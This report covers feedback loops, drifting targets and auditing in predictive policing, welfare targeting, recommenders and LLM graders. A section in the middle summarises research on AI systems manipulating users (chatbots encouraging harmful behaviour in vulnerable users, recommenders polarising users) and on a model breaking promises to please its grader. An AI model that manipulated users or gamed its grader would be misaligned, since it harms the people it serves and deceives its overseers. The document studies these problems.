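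### The Oakland simulation

PredPol, the policing product on which Ensign and colleagues tested their correction, divides a city into small squares and ranks them by predicted crime. Brantingham, Valasik and Mohler, in *Does Predictive Policing Lead to Biased Arrests?*, give the formula for a square's predicted crime rate λ at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ θω e^(−ω(t − tᵢ))

Here μ is the square's baseline rate and the tᵢ are the times of its past crimes. Each recorded crime raises the predicted rate by θω, and this boost decays at rate ω. If ω were 0.1 per day, the boost would halve in about a week.

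Lum and Isaac (2016), in *To predict and serve?*, ran this algorithm on real drug-crime records from Oakland, California. They estimated where drug users lived, using a national health survey and a synthetic population that matched the city's demographics. Estimated drug use varied little between neighbourhoods, but drug arrests were about 200 times as common in two largely non-white, low-income areas as elsewhere.

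The algorithm then chose squares for extra patrols on each day of 2011. It would have targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although the two groups' estimated drug use was similar. This disparity came from the existing records and did not depend on a feedback loop.

To create a loop, Lum and Isaac assumed that officers would find 20 per cent more crime in each targeted square and added the extra crimes to the data for later predictions. The algorithm then predicted with increasing confidence that most crime was in the squares it had targeted.

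The simulation shows how the software would respond if patrols uncovered more crime, but the 20 per cent increase was an assumption and no real patrols were involved. The assumption also prevents the runaway growth seen in the urn model, because a square that police target every day ends up with only 1.2 times its real records.

Where drug users live may be a poor indicator of where drug crimes happen. The Human Rights Data Analysis Group's *FAQs on Predictive Policing and Bias* (2016) replies that about 65 per cent of the recorded incidents concerned possession, and that the loop doesn't depend on the drug-use estimates. This is true, but the loop does depend on officers finding and recording more crime wherever the software sends them. Brantingham and colleagues object that most such software uses crimes that the public reports, such as burglary, instead of drug arrests. Extra patrols affect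 those records less.

### Later simulations

Semsar, Waters and colleagues (2026), in *A Comparative Simulation Study of the Fairness and Accuracy of Predictive Policing*, simulated 300 days of policing with crime records from Baltimore. They found feedback loops in both predictive policing and traditional hot-spot policing, which uses simple statistics to find high-crime areas. Predictive policing was fairer and more accurate on average over the 300 days, but its bias grew faster, so hot-spot policing might have done better in a longer simulation. In some versions, the loop sent more police to white neighbourhoods, so the direction of a loop can't be assumed from the Oakland results.

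Semsar and colleagues also describe an earlier simulation in which PredPol's method turned randomly scattered crimes into clear hot spots within 48 days. No hot spots formed when the researchers removed the feedback. But the simulation sent police only to the ten highest-ranked regions, so the shortage of police may have caused the hot spots as much as the algorithm did. A simulation of Bogotá that they describe suggests that public reports aren't neutral either. Districts where victims reported less crime got fewer predicted hot spots, whatever their true crime rate.

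New research still relies heavily on simulation. For example, *Unmasking Algorithmic Bias in Predictive Policing* (Barman and Barman, 2026) simulates patrols in several cities.

### What leaked predictions show

Records of real predictions rarely show what officers did. The Markup (2021) analysed 5.9 million predictions that PredPol had left on an unsecured server, covering 38 American cities and counties. Areas with more predictions tended to have more Black, Latino and low-income residents. In 33 of the 38 places, most low-income households lived in areas with more predictions than the median.

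In arrest data from eleven police departments, areas where PredPol sometimes predicted crime had the same arrest rates on days with a prediction as on days without one. If the predictions had sent officers to these areas and led them to make more arrests, the rates should have been higher on days with a prediction. This comparison could miss a slow feedback loop, since years of extra patrols might raise an area's arrests on both kinds of days.

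Nearly every department refused to release records of whether officers had visited the predicted squares, but Plainfield, New Jersey, released them. According to The Markup's *How We Assessed the Accuracy of Predictive Policing Software* (2023), PredPol made 23,760 predictions there in about ten months of 2018. Officers were in the predicted square at the predicted time for 129 of them, or 0.5 per cent, and officials said even those visits were coincidences. Because the police ignored the software, a feedback loop could hardly have formed there.

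Other officials respond much more to software. In the US, for example, releases fell abruptly after the detention tool was changed. The fact that one police force ignored its predictions is therefore weak evidence about feedback loops in benefits or detention.

### Before-and-after comparisons

Changes in police strategy can greatly alter crime records. *Human in the Loop* (Isaac, 2018) describes how New York's police began to pursue minor offences more aggressively in the 1990s. Arrests for possessing marijuana in public rose from 1,851 in 1994 to 39,212 in 2003, mostly in Black and Latino neighbourhoods. Such arrests by the housing police rose from zero to 3,769, while those by the transit police fell from 499 in 1995 to 57, as the effort moved from transit stations to public housing.

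Public marijuana possession is unlikely to have increased twentyfold in nine years, so most of the rise probably reflects police decisions. No algorithm was involved, but a model trained on the 2003 records would have identified public housing as a centre of drug crime.

*Algorithmic Policing* (Jabri, 2023) comes closer to measuring a loop. A large American police force used PredPol to direct its day patrols. On 20 November 2019, it added home and commercial burglaries to the crimes PredPol predicted, which changed the list of map squares given to officers. PredPol kept calculating the old list without showing it to officers, so Jabri could compare squares on the patrol list with similar squares that would have been on it without the change.

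Serious property and violent crime was about 30 per cent lower in the squares on the list, or about 3 fewer incidents per 1,000 squares in each shift. The crime did not appear to move to neighbouring squares. But calls about gunshots rose by about 0.5 per 1,000, and there was weaker evidence that traffic incidents also rose.

These results suggest that the direction of a loop depends on the type of crime. A square's predicted risk falls when police deter car theft there, and rises when they uncover offences that nobody would otherwise have reported. This force gave PredPol data on gunshot calls and several serious crimes. The fall in serious crime was more than five times the rise in gunshot calls, so PredPol may have become less likely overall to pick the same squares again.

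Racial disparities in arrests still grew. Arrests of white people for serious violent crimes fell in the listed squares, while arrests of Black people showed no clear change. A police force could therefore treat people more unequally even if the feedback loop in its predictions is self-correcting.

Jabri measured how patrols affected crime and arrests, but not how the resulting records affected later predictions. Jabri also had no direct record of where officers went.

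### The Los Angeles trial

The trial that Brantingham and colleagues analysed took place in three divisions of the Los Angeles Police Department between November 2011 and January 2013. Each day, officers received a map of 20 squares to patrol when they had time. The map was randomly chosen to come from either PredPol's algorithm or a police analyst, and the officers did not know which. The maps targeted burglary, car theft and theft from cars.

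The share of arrests in each ethnic group did not differ significantly between the two kinds of day (p = 0.70). Total arrests were unchanged in two divisions and slightly lower on algorithm days in the third. Inside the mapped squares, arrests roughly doubled when the algorithm chose them, but these squares also had more reported crime. The researchers therefore compared the number of arrests per reported crime:

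| Division | Days with analyst's map | Days with algorithm's map | Arrests per 100 crimes, analyst's squares | Arrests per 100 crimes, algorithm's squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foothill | 62 | 62 | 14.9 | 8.5 |
| North Hollywood | 82 | 70 | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Southwest | 117 | 117 | 10.3 | 10.7 |

Only the difference in Foothill was statistically significant, and there the algorithm's squares had fewer arrests per crime.

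The trial is good evidence that switching from the analysts' maps to the algorithm's caused no large, quick change in the ethnic mix of arrests. It is much weaker evidence about feedback loops. If the analysts were already sending patrols to neighbourhoods that police watched too closely, an algorithm that did the same would produce a similar mix of arrests, so the comparison can't show whether either map was fair.

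Switching maps from day to day also hides any effect that builds up slowly. Crimes recorded on analyst days presumably entered the same history that the algorithm used for its next forecast. Suppose a loop raised arrests in one neighbourhood by 1 per cent a month, whichever map officers had that day. After six months, arrests would be about 6 per cent higher on both kinds of day, and the trial would find no difference. No division took part for longer than eight months, so a slower loop would have had little time to develop.

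Dividing arrests by reported crimes could also hide a feedback loop. If extra patrols led officers to record more offences and make more arrests, both numbers could rise while the ratio stayed the same. This is less likely for the burglaries and thefts that the maps targeted, but the researchers counted every type of crime.

Brantingham and colleagues acknowledge that arrests are an imperfect measure of other police contacts, such as stops and searches, and say there may be reason for pessimism about systems that use arrests or discretionary offences as data. Brantingham and Mohler co-founded PredPol and were directors of it, which is a clear conflict of interest. But as The Markup notes, a 2018 study led by one of the founders reported an unfavourable result, estimating that PredPol would have given Latino residents of Indianapolis two to four times as much patrol as white residents.

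Randomising whole districts in a trial would make it easier to keep their records separate. In *The Philadelphia predictive policing experiment*, Ratcliffe, Taylor and colleagues (2020) assigned 20 police districts to one of three patrol responses or a control group to see whether the patrols reduced crime, but they did not test for feedback loops.

### Poverty tests that go out of date

Accuracy can also decline without a feedback loop. Many low- and middle-income countries lack reliable income records, so they use a proxy means test, which estimates how poor a household is from traits such as its number of rooms, number of children and indoor plumbing. (The South African test of the same name relied on government databases and bank accounts instead.)

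Aiken, Ohlenburg and Blumenstock (2023), in *Moving targets*, used ten years of national surveys from four African countries to measure how quickly these tests go out of date. The rate of wrongful inclusions and exclusions averaged 42.4 per cent with current data, and rose by an average of 1.7 percentage points for each year without an update. A version of the study covering six low- and middle-income countries found a similar rise of 1.5 to 1.9 points a year.

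Programmes typically update their tests only every five to eight years. If a programme has exactly as many places as there are eligible households, each household it wrongly includes takes the place of an eligible one. At the rates from the four countries, such a programme would miss 424 of every 1,000 eligible households when its data are current, 509 after five years and 560 after eight. Most of these exclusions come from the test's original inaccuracy, but the delay adds 85 by the fifth year and 136 by the eighth.

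Aiken and colleagues divide the decline into model decay and data decay. Model decay is concept drift. For example, owning a phone might once have been a sign of wealth but later become common among poor families. The programme can correct this by retraining the model on a new survey.

Data decay happens when a household's circumstances change but its file does not. A family that has lost its main earner and sold its motorbike may still appear on file with both. Someone has to collect the family's details again, because a retrained model would still use the outdated answers.

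Outdated household data contributes about three times as much to the overall decline as an outdated model. Families that have become poor since the last survey are therefore especially likely to be wrongly excluded, and may have to wait years for another chance. Aiken and colleagues weighed the cost of surveys against the cost of misdirected benefits, and estimate that most programmes should update both the data and the model every one to three years.

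This is stronger evidence of drift than a simulation with invented changes, because the surveys recorded real changes in households. But the study applied the tests to survey data instead of following a working programme, and it does not show that the tests' decisions caused the decline.

### Tax, credit and medicine

Recent tax experiments have compared algorithms with officials but have not tested for feedback loops. In *Algorithms and Bureaucrats*, Bachas, Brockmeyer and colleagues (2025) had tax inspectors choose half of Senegal's annual audits and a risk-scoring algorithm choose the other half. The audits chosen by the algorithm were less likely to take place, and when they did, they found less evasion. In *Discretion versus algorithms*, Knebelmann, Pouliquen and Sarr (2026) studied property taxes in Senegal's capital and found that algorithms valued homes more accurately and fairly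 than officials using their own judgment. Researchers could use the audit experiment to test for feedback loops by training separate models on the two halves and comparing whom each would audit over several years.

*PAC Learnability in the Presence of Performativity* (2025) uses real loan data but simulates how predictions affect defaults. When the simulated effect is very strong, a model can reach almost perfect accuracy by making predictions that cause the outcomes they predict.

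Hospitals have tracked models after deployment, but feedback is hard to separate from other causes of decline. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* reports a small but statistically significant fall in accuracy for a model that predicts deaths after surgery. The original model covered both inpatients and outpatients, but the later test covered only inpatients, which may explain the fall. Successful treatment can also make a good model look worse, as *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* describes. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* proposes a way to correct for such treatment effects when hospitals check a model's accuracy.

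### How much rests on measurement?

In policing, the studies cover different parts of the loop:

| Evidence | Did officers follow the predictions? | Did patrols change the records? | Did new records change later predictions? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oakland simulation | Assumed | Assumed | Yes, in the simulation |
| Plainfield records | Almost never | Too few visits to tell | Not tested |
| Jabri's comparison | Probably, judging by gunshot calls | Yes, in both directions | Not tested |
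| Los Angeles trial | Officers logged their visits | Unclear, as the algorithm's squares had more crime | Not tested |

The effect of new records on predictions follows directly from PredPol's formula, so it needs less field evidence than the other parts of the feedback loop. The main uncertainties are whether officers follow the software and whether they deter more crime than they uncover. New York's marijuana arrests and Jabri's results support the claim that police activity can change the data. But the claim that small differences grow until one area gets nearly all the patrols still rests on mathematical models and simulations.

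A direct test would randomly assign whole districts to use the software or not for several years, and keep a hidden set of predictions for each district, as PredPol happened to do in the force that Jabri studied. Researchers could then see whether predictions in the districts that used the software moved steadily further from those in the other districts, and from independent estimates of crime.

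## Can the software change its own target?

Feedback loops in policing may change the records that software learns from, but the software still predicts recorded crime. How the software learns determines whether it can also change what it selects for without anyone redefining the target.

An ordinary prediction model cannot change its own target. Training sets its weights, and after launch the model only applies them, so the same file gets the same score until somebody retrains or replaces the model. Any change comes from people who rewrite the target or from new labels. For example, the Dutch childcare model stopped using citizenship in 2018 after the benefits office retrained it on new examples. Even a model that retrains automatically every night only fits the latest labels. Its predictions may influence those labels, as in performative prediction, but its training does not reward it for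 influencing them in a useful direction.

### Systems that earn rewards over time

In reinforcement learning, software takes actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts its behaviour to increase that reward. If later rewards count as well as immediate ones, the software can learn to change people in ways that increase later rewards.

Suppose an agency rewards a system for how accurately it predicts errors in benefit payments. The system is right about 95 of 100 households with steady wages and 70 of 100 with irregular wages, so its accuracy is 165 / 200, or 82.5 per cent. It also decides which households must send in documents. If it sends so many requests to households with irregular wages that half of them stop claiming, it will be right about 130 of the remaining 150, or 86.7 per cent, even though its predictions are no better for either group.

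Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) named this effect in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*. Auto-induced distributional shift is a change in a system's data caused by its own behaviour. It can be desirable, as when a collision alarm prevents the crashes it predicts. It becomes a problem when a system can improve its results by causing a change its owners do not want.

A system may never find a way to change its own target, even when one exists. Krueger and colleagues tested when systems do find one, using a simple task in which a program guesses two random numbers each round. Both numbers average zero, so the best guess for each is zero. But if the program guesses more than 0.5 for one of them, the other will be zero in the next round. With squared error and a variance of 1 for both numbers, a guess just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the average error in the current round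 and removes 1 in the next. Over ten rounds, the total error averages 20 if the program always guesses zero for both numbers, and about 13.5 if it guesses just above 0.5 for the first number every round.

Programs that learned only from their current error almost never used the trick of making their own later rounds easier. Many began to use it when the researchers added population-based training, a common way to tune models that trains several copies side by side and regularly replaces the weakest fifth with copies of the strongest. Copies that had made their later rounds easier therefore tended to survive. The measure of success stayed the same throughout, so a supplier could introduce this behaviour through what looks like a routine engineering change.

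In a simulated news recommender, the same training method made users' interests and the mix of users shift faster. One remedy was to move the programs between separate copies of the environment so that they could not benefit from their own earlier actions. This largely fixed the problem in the simple tests but did not work well in the recommender.

### Later experiments on changing users

In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Kasirzadeh and Evans (2021) simulated a recommender that offers a user 30 political articles, one at a time, and earns a reward for clicks. They assumed that articles from the opposing side make people more partisan. With left-wing users, the system first inferred their politics, then showed them mostly right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked, and finally returned to left-wing articles, which they now clicked more often. It exploited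 polarisation with four of the five simulated users, all except the centrist.

A rough calculation shows how this increases clicks. If a user clicks on 30 per cent of articles from their own side, 30 such articles bring 9 clicks. Suppose the system instead starts with ten opposing articles. The user clicks on only one, but seeing them raises the user's click rate for their own side to 75 per cent, the highest the simulation allowed. The remaining 20 articles, all from the user's side, then bring 15 clicks, for a total of 16.

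Click counts would make a shift in users' preferences look like an improvement. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022) compares two versions of a simulated recommender. The ordinary version scored 7.49 by users' preferences after it had shifted them, but −0.08 by their initial preferences. The version with a penalty for shifting preferences scored 5.28 by users' later preferences and 6.21 by their initial ones.

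Such a system can also single out a small vulnerable group. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained a chatbot on approval from simulated users. Even when only 2 per cent of users rewarded it for encouraging harmful behaviour, such as drug use, the chatbot learned to recognise and encourage them while treating the others normally. A check of 100 random conversations would include about two of these users. Recognising them may be harder in practice, because the researchers had written signs of gullibility or dependence into their backgrounds.

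These experiments show that software can find such strategies when they exist. The researchers decided how the simulated people would respond, so the results cannot show how often such strategies exist in real services.

### What real deployments add

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) reports a field experiment on a short-video platform in which sleep reminders meant to reduce late-night use increased it by 14.75 per cent. The effect lasted for weeks after the experiment. The researchers argue that the campaign revealed a strong existing demand for the promoted content, and that the recommender updated itself to supply more of it, against its owner's aim.

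A much older government example is the system that New York State's tax department began using in December 2009 to recommend the next step against each debtor, such as a warrant or a levy on assets. Abe, Melville and colleagues (2011), in *Optimizing Debt Collections Using Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, explain that the system calculates a warrant's value partly from the money that later steps will bring in, within legal and staffing limits. Revenue rose by 8 per cent from 2009 to 2010, compared with a usual 2 to 4 per cent a year. The number of warrants fell by 9 per cent and levies by 3 per cent.

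The fall in enforcement is encouraging, but Abe and colleagues report no test of whether the system changed debtors' behaviour or finances in ways that made later collection more profitable. According to *Integrating Reward Maximization and Population Estimation* (2022), a study of American tax audits, public bodies had not yet widely adopted methods that learn from a sequence of decisions. None of these studies tests whether a public authority's deployed system has learned to change the people it scores.

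### Language models that apply written criteria

A language model can classify people without training on an agency's past cases. Staff write the criteria in a prompt, attach a file and ask for a decision. What the criteria select for then depends on the model, which usually belongs to another company. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) points out that an update by that company can alter decisions with no visible change in the agency's code. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (2025) notes that providers may also retire a version without notice, which can make its earlier judgments impossible to reproduce.

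A new version can have a very large effect. In *Same Papers, Different Verdicts*, Guo (2026) had twenty models review the same submissions to a machine-learning conference, with the same instructions. The table shows the share of papers that each successive version of Claude Opus rated worth accepting.

| Reviewer | Papers on the accept side |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 82% |
| Opus 4.7 | 46% |
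| Opus 4.8 | 54% |
| Opus 5 | 17% |
| Opus 5.5 (September 2026) | 12% |
| Human reviewers | 31% of reviews |

These figures come from 22 to 24 papers, but a larger test on 183 randomly drawn papers also showed a drop between the first and last versions, of 52 points. Running the same version twice changed the verdict on at most one paper. When both versions were told that about 30 per cent of submissions are accepted, they still differed by 79 points.

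Opus 5.5 may simply find more faults. Neutral rewrites of its reviews listed a median of 27 weaknesses per paper, compared with 12 for Opus 4.6, and another model rated most of the weaknesses from both versions as supported by the papers' text. Even so, an agency that kept its old threshold after a change like this would refuse far more people without changing the wording of its criteria.

A newer model can grade more leniently or more harshly than the one it replaces. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) compared five pairs of older and newer models on 977 Brazilian practice essays, marked out of 1,000. Two of the newer models were more lenient and three were harsher, with changes ranging from a 125-point increase to a 133-point decrease. A school that switched models between years could see scores fall by 133 points even if its students wrote just as well as the previous year's.

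Averages can also hide a change in who gets selected. If every score moves by the same amount, an organisation can adjust its threshold, but a new threshold can't restore the old order once proposals have changed places. Zhang and Yang (2026) tested three pairs of models on research proposals in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*. After a small update to one Mistral model, 59 per cent of the proposals in the top 30 per cent changed, and 93 per cent of all proposals received the same score. The new version still wrote specific reasons for each score, so a manager who read only the reasons could easily have missed the problem.

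### Prompts and past cases

The people who write the criteria may change them as they see results. *Who Validates the Validators?* (2024) calls this criteria drift. Developers in its study refined their criteria while grading a model's outputs, so a new model with different outputs can lead them to different criteria. *Policy-as-Prompt* (2025) found that even reformatting a content moderation policy changed accuracy on hate speech by about five points, while average accuracy barely moved.

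Past cases can shift decisions even if the model and prompt stay the same. Some systems search for similar cases and show them to the model alongside the rules. Yao, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Retrieved Past Cases Influence LLM Approval Decisions*, using refund, warranty and claim requests that could reasonably be approved or denied. In one, a guest wanted a refund because the hot water ran out after ten minutes. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash approved the request in three of six attempts with no past cases, in none with three similar cases marked as denied, and in all six with the same cases marked as approved.

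Across 65 requests, changing the recorded decisions from denial to approval raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 39.1 percentage points. Warning the model that past decisions might be wrong reduced the effect to 21.8 points. The largest Claude and GPT models did not follow the recorded decisions in this way, but the facts of past cases still affected them. When the researchers removed the recorded decisions, strong past cases made a borderline request look weaker, and approvals fell.

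An agency that stores each new decision and shows it to the model in later cases could therefore create a feedback loop without retraining the model. One wrongful refusal could make the next more likely. The effect would probably be smaller in a normal caseload than in this experiment, because most requests are less borderline.

### Evidence on people

*Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, 2026) reports that many organisations screen applicants with general-purpose language models that they have not adapted to the task, and that many of the models tested could not consistently pick the better-qualified candidate. *Can AI Judge You?* (Roy, Majumdar and Deb, 2026) tested four models on 210 résumés and found little or no bias based on names. But when a model compared two candidates, their order significantly affected its choice.

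*Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) changed the wording and layout of résumés but kept the qualifications the same. This reversed 29.6 per cent of paired decisions by one small open model and 41.4 per cent by another. Recruiters may add a shift of their own. Some recruiters interviewed for *Resume-ing Control* (2026) responded to an overload of AI-generated information by relying more on instinct and "culture fit".

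In content moderation, changing the model could change which groups get protection. *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (2026) reports that platforms increasingly use prompted language models to classify speech. When sentences differed only in the group they attacked, two models missed hatred against women more often than hatred against other groups, by 8.3 and 4.4 percentage points. One model had a similar weakness in detecting hatred against immigrants.

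The hiring experiments measured the effects of format and presentation, and the moderation study compared different models. The large effects of new versions come from research papers, proposals and essays. It is reasonable to expect similar shifts in decisions about people, but these studies did not measure them in live hiring or moderation and did not cover benefits or policing.

### When a model learns what its grader rewards

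During training, a language model can influence its own reward more directly. Developers often ask people to choose the better of two answers, then train a second model to predict those choices and use its predictions as the reward. Suppose the language model's best answers also tend to promote a certain brand. People choose them for their quality, but the reward model may learn to give higher scores to answers that promote the brand, and further training then makes the language model promote it more. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes this process, in which a model's own outputs distort the preferences it learns from.

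A model can also learn to pursue whatever it expects to be rewarded by its grader, the automated process that scores its answers. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) studied versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one reinforcement learning run without safety training. They trained one copy of each version on documents stating that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leaders preferred honesty, and another on documents stating the reverse. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking a promise.

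| Stage of training | Broke the promise, grader said to reward finishing | Broke the promise, grader said to reward honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 points, so the later version's behaviour depended much more on its beliefs about the grader. On coding tasks, later versions also increasingly prioritised the grader over users or developers.

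This result about how training shapes a model's behaviour comes from tests of coding and honesty, in which no model classified people. A conventional fraud score has no beliefs about a grader, so the finding does not apply to it. A language model that handles benefit claims might have such beliefs, and might refuse more claims if it expected auditors to look only for wrongful approvals. The study did not test this, but researchers could do so by giving two copies of a model opposite beliefs about what auditors penalise and comparing their decisions on the same claims.

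## How can an audit detect that a target has moved?

A target can move while the accuracy an agency reports stays the same, so an auditor has to find out what the system now selects people for and compare that with what its owner originally wanted.

### Write down the goal, then recover every version

The auditor starts by writing down the system's goal, because everything else will be judged against it. The goal should be specific enough that the system could fail to meet it. Almost any result could satisfy "reduce fraud and error", so a better goal would be "find people who hide income on purpose, and delay nobody else's payment by more than a week". The best sources for the goal are documents older than the system, such as the law, the budget request and the first instructions to staff, because this year's manual may contain a target that has already drifted.

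The next job is to list the exact target, label, threshold and use for every version since launch. For the invented housing agency, the list might look like this:

| From | Target | When staff record it | Threshold | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | Overpayment of at least €600 | After the appeal period | 0.30 | Home visit |
| 2024 | Overpayment of at least €600 | On the day of the visit | 0.30 | Home visit |
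| 2025 | Overpayment of at least €600 | On the day of the visit | 0.15 | Home visit |
| 2026 | Overpayment of at least €600 | On the day of the visit | 0.15 | Home visit and payment freeze |

The target is worded the same way in every row, so an auditor who asked only for the definition would find no change. But by 2026 the agency freezes payments at half the score it once required for a visit, and its labels include debts that an appeal might have cancelled.

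If the agency has kept its old versions, the auditor can run them again, changing one thing at a time:

| Files | Model | Threshold | Single parents among those selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 2022 | 2022 | 20% |
| 2026 | 2022 | 2022 | 24% |
| 2026 | 2026 | 2022 | 35% |
| 2026 | 2026 | 2026 | 38% |

In this invented example, 4 points of the 18-point rise come from changes in the population, 11 from the new model and 3 from the lower threshold. Making the changes in another order would divide the rise slightly differently. A rerun can't show whether staff have started treating people on the list more harshly, because the list is the same however they are treated. The auditor needs records of what staff did to people at each level of the score to detect this.

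### Compare the proxy with something better

The auditor can then check the proxy against a better measure of the goal, as researchers did when they compared hospital costs with patients' illnesses. For fraud, experienced staff could read a few hundred complete files and judge whether each claimant meant to deceive. They should not know the score, the version or the original finding, and two people should read each file so the auditor can measure how often they agree. If they found deception in 30 of 100 overpayments from the 2022 version and in 12 of 100 from the 2026 version, that would be direct evidence of target drift, even if both versions predicted overpayments equally well. The auditor should repeat the comparison within each group, since the proxy may have become worse for only one of them.

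Last, the auditor tests who is selected and who is wrongly flagged, using three rates for each group:

selection rate = people selected / everyone scored

hit rate = people selected who have the target outcome / people selected

wrongly flagged rate = people selected without the target outcome / everyone without it

The wrongly flagged rate matters most to an honest claimant, because it is the chance that the system will flag them. It is also the hardest to calculate, since most of the people in its denominator have never been inspected. Many agencies also lack data on ethnicity or disability. A national statistics office that holds such data can help by matching the agency's list to its own records and returning only the totals for each group.

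| Step | Code | Data | Staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Write down the goal | None | None | Policy officials and lawyers |
| Recover each version | Training scripts, settings and their history | Label definitions and records of actions | Developers and the people who enter labels |
| Compare the proxy with a better measure | None, if the agency saved its scores | Scores linked to independent outcomes and to groups | Specialists who can interpret the files |
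| Test selection and wrongful flags | A model the auditor can run | Scores for everyone, with outcomes for a random sample | Inspectors |

Outsiders who have only the published results can still calculate some of these rates, but they can't change one trait in a file and see how the score changes. The journalists who studied Rotterdam's model needed its code and training data to do that.

### Why hit rates can mislead

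Agencies usually know their hit rates, so they can easily compare them between groups, but this comparison, known as an outcome test, is not enough on its own. The test assumes that a lower hit rate reflects weaker grounds for checking. If inspectors find an error in 40 per cent of checks on one group and 20 per cent on another, they seem to be checking the second group on weaker suspicion.

But a hit rate is an average over everyone above the threshold, and the test is meant to reveal how the agency treats people right at the threshold. Suppose an agency checks everybody with at least a 20 per cent risk of an error:

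| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People checked with a 25% risk | 80 | 20 |
| People checked with a 75% risk | 20 | 80 |
| Errors found | 35 | 65 |
| Hit rate | 35% | 65% |

The threshold is the same for both groups, yet the outcome test suggests that the agency is too hard on group A. If the agency also starts checking 20 people in group B whose risk is only 15 per cent, group B's hit rate falls to 57 per cent. That is still far above group A's, so the test does not detect the harsher treatment of group B. Statisticians call this problem infra-marginality. An auditor can reduce it by comparing only people just above each group's threshold, but there may be few of them, and the comparison depends on accurate estimates of their risk.

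Hit rates also depend on how thoroughly inspectors check. Neil Couling, who leads work on fraud at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), gave MPs an example, recorded in the Public Accounts Committee's *Tackling fraud and error in benefit expenditure 2024-25* (2025). The department had suspended some controls during the pandemic, and when staff later reviewed the claims, they found puzzlingly little fraud. Its analysts explained that their checks for the official fraud statistics were much more detailed. The department then based a new programme, targeted case reviews, on the analysts' method.

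These reviews had a hit rate of about 20 per cent at first, against a forecast of 24 per cent. Couling said the forecast counted every error, even one of a penny, while the reviews targeted larger errors and had saved 11 per cent more than planned. The hit rate later reached about 28 per cent, after the department moved from a partial review to a full one. An auditor who treated these three percentages as a trend would be comparing different measures.

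### What random inspection adds

Random inspection gives the auditor outcomes for people the system would not have flagged. Suppose the housing agency visits the 2,000 highest-scoring of its 20,000 households and finds the target overpayment in 800 of them. This 40 per cent hit rate doesn't show how many overpayments the system misses, or what share of households without one it wrongly flags. The agency therefore also checks a random sample of the households below the threshold and finds such an overpayment in 10 per cent of them, which implies about 1,800 missed cases among the other 18,000 households. The system therefore finds 800 of roughly 2,600 overpayments and wrongly flags 1,200 of the roughly 17,400 households without one, or about 7 per cent.

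Untargeted checks have to be as thorough as targeted ones, and inspectors shouldn't know which are which. Otherwise they may search harder when they expect to find something.

Small groups are a harder problem. To detect a change in an error rate from p₁ to p₂ with the usual standards (a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and an 80 per cent chance of noticing a real change), the number of people needed in each of the two samples is about

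n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₂ − p₁)²

For a rise from 20 to 25 per cent, this gives

n = 7.84 × (0.16 + 0.1875) / 0.0025 ≈ 1,090

CNAF, the French family benefits agency, inspects 6,000 random households a year. A group that makes up 3 per cent of the population would have about 180 households in that sample. If the agency compared one year's sample from before a change with one from after it, it would detect a rise in a rate within the group from 20 to 25 per cent only about one time in five. The rate would have to reach about 33 per cent for the agency to have the usual 80 per cent chance of detecting the rise. To have the same chance of detecting the smaller rise, the agency would need to combine six years of samples on each side of the change, and it would probably have replaced the model by then.

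An agency can instead deliberately inspect more people from the small group. If it samples the group at six times the normal rate, it gets about 1,080 of them, and it counts each as one sixth of a person when it calculates figures for the whole population. In France, the extra 900 inspections would reach only about 0.2 per cent of such a group. In a city like Rotterdam, with roughly 30,000 welfare recipients, the whole group would number 900, and the city would have to investigate nearly all of them to learn whether it was treating them fairly. An auditor there may be able to detect only large changes.

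### Monitoring between audits

The cheapest form of monitoring tracks the input data, such as how many claimants have moved house or work irregular hours. It can show that the population has changed, but not that the relationship between inputs and outcomes has changed. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 claimants move house each year. In the first year, 80 of those 200 have unreported income, and in the second year only 30 do. The share who moved is 20 per cent in both years, so an auditor would need the outcome data to see that moving house has become a much weaker sign of unreported income.

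Outcomes often arrive late, however. If tribunals overturn a fifth of an agency's findings but take up to a year to do so, a December report might show 20 per cent of January's findings overturned and 4 per cent of October's. The agency would appear to have improved greatly. A fair audit would compare both months' findings at the same age, such as two months after the decision, and check them again later.

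Monitoring is harder still when the agency's own action changes the outcome. *Monitoring machine learning-based risk prediction algorithms in the presence of performativity* (Feng, Gossmann and colleagues, 2024) discusses a hospital program that predicts septic shock. Doctors give more antibiotics to patients with high scores, so nobody learns what would have happened to them with standard care alone. The hospital could monitor only the patients who got standard care, but these are mostly people with low scores, and the mix changes as doctors' trust in the program rises or falls.

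The benefits agency that phones high-scoring claimants would have the same difficulty. Suppose its model is right in spring, but by autumn the true risk in the high-scoring group has risen from 50 to 70 per cent and staff have started phoning nearly everyone in that group.

| Claimants whom nobody phoned | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted risk 10%: overpaid / total | 90 / 900 | 90 / 900 |
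| Predicted risk 50%: overpaid / total | 25 / 50 | 7 / 10 |
| Overpayment rate, both groups together | 12.1% | 10.7% |
| Overpayment rate where the model predicted 50% | 50% | 70% |

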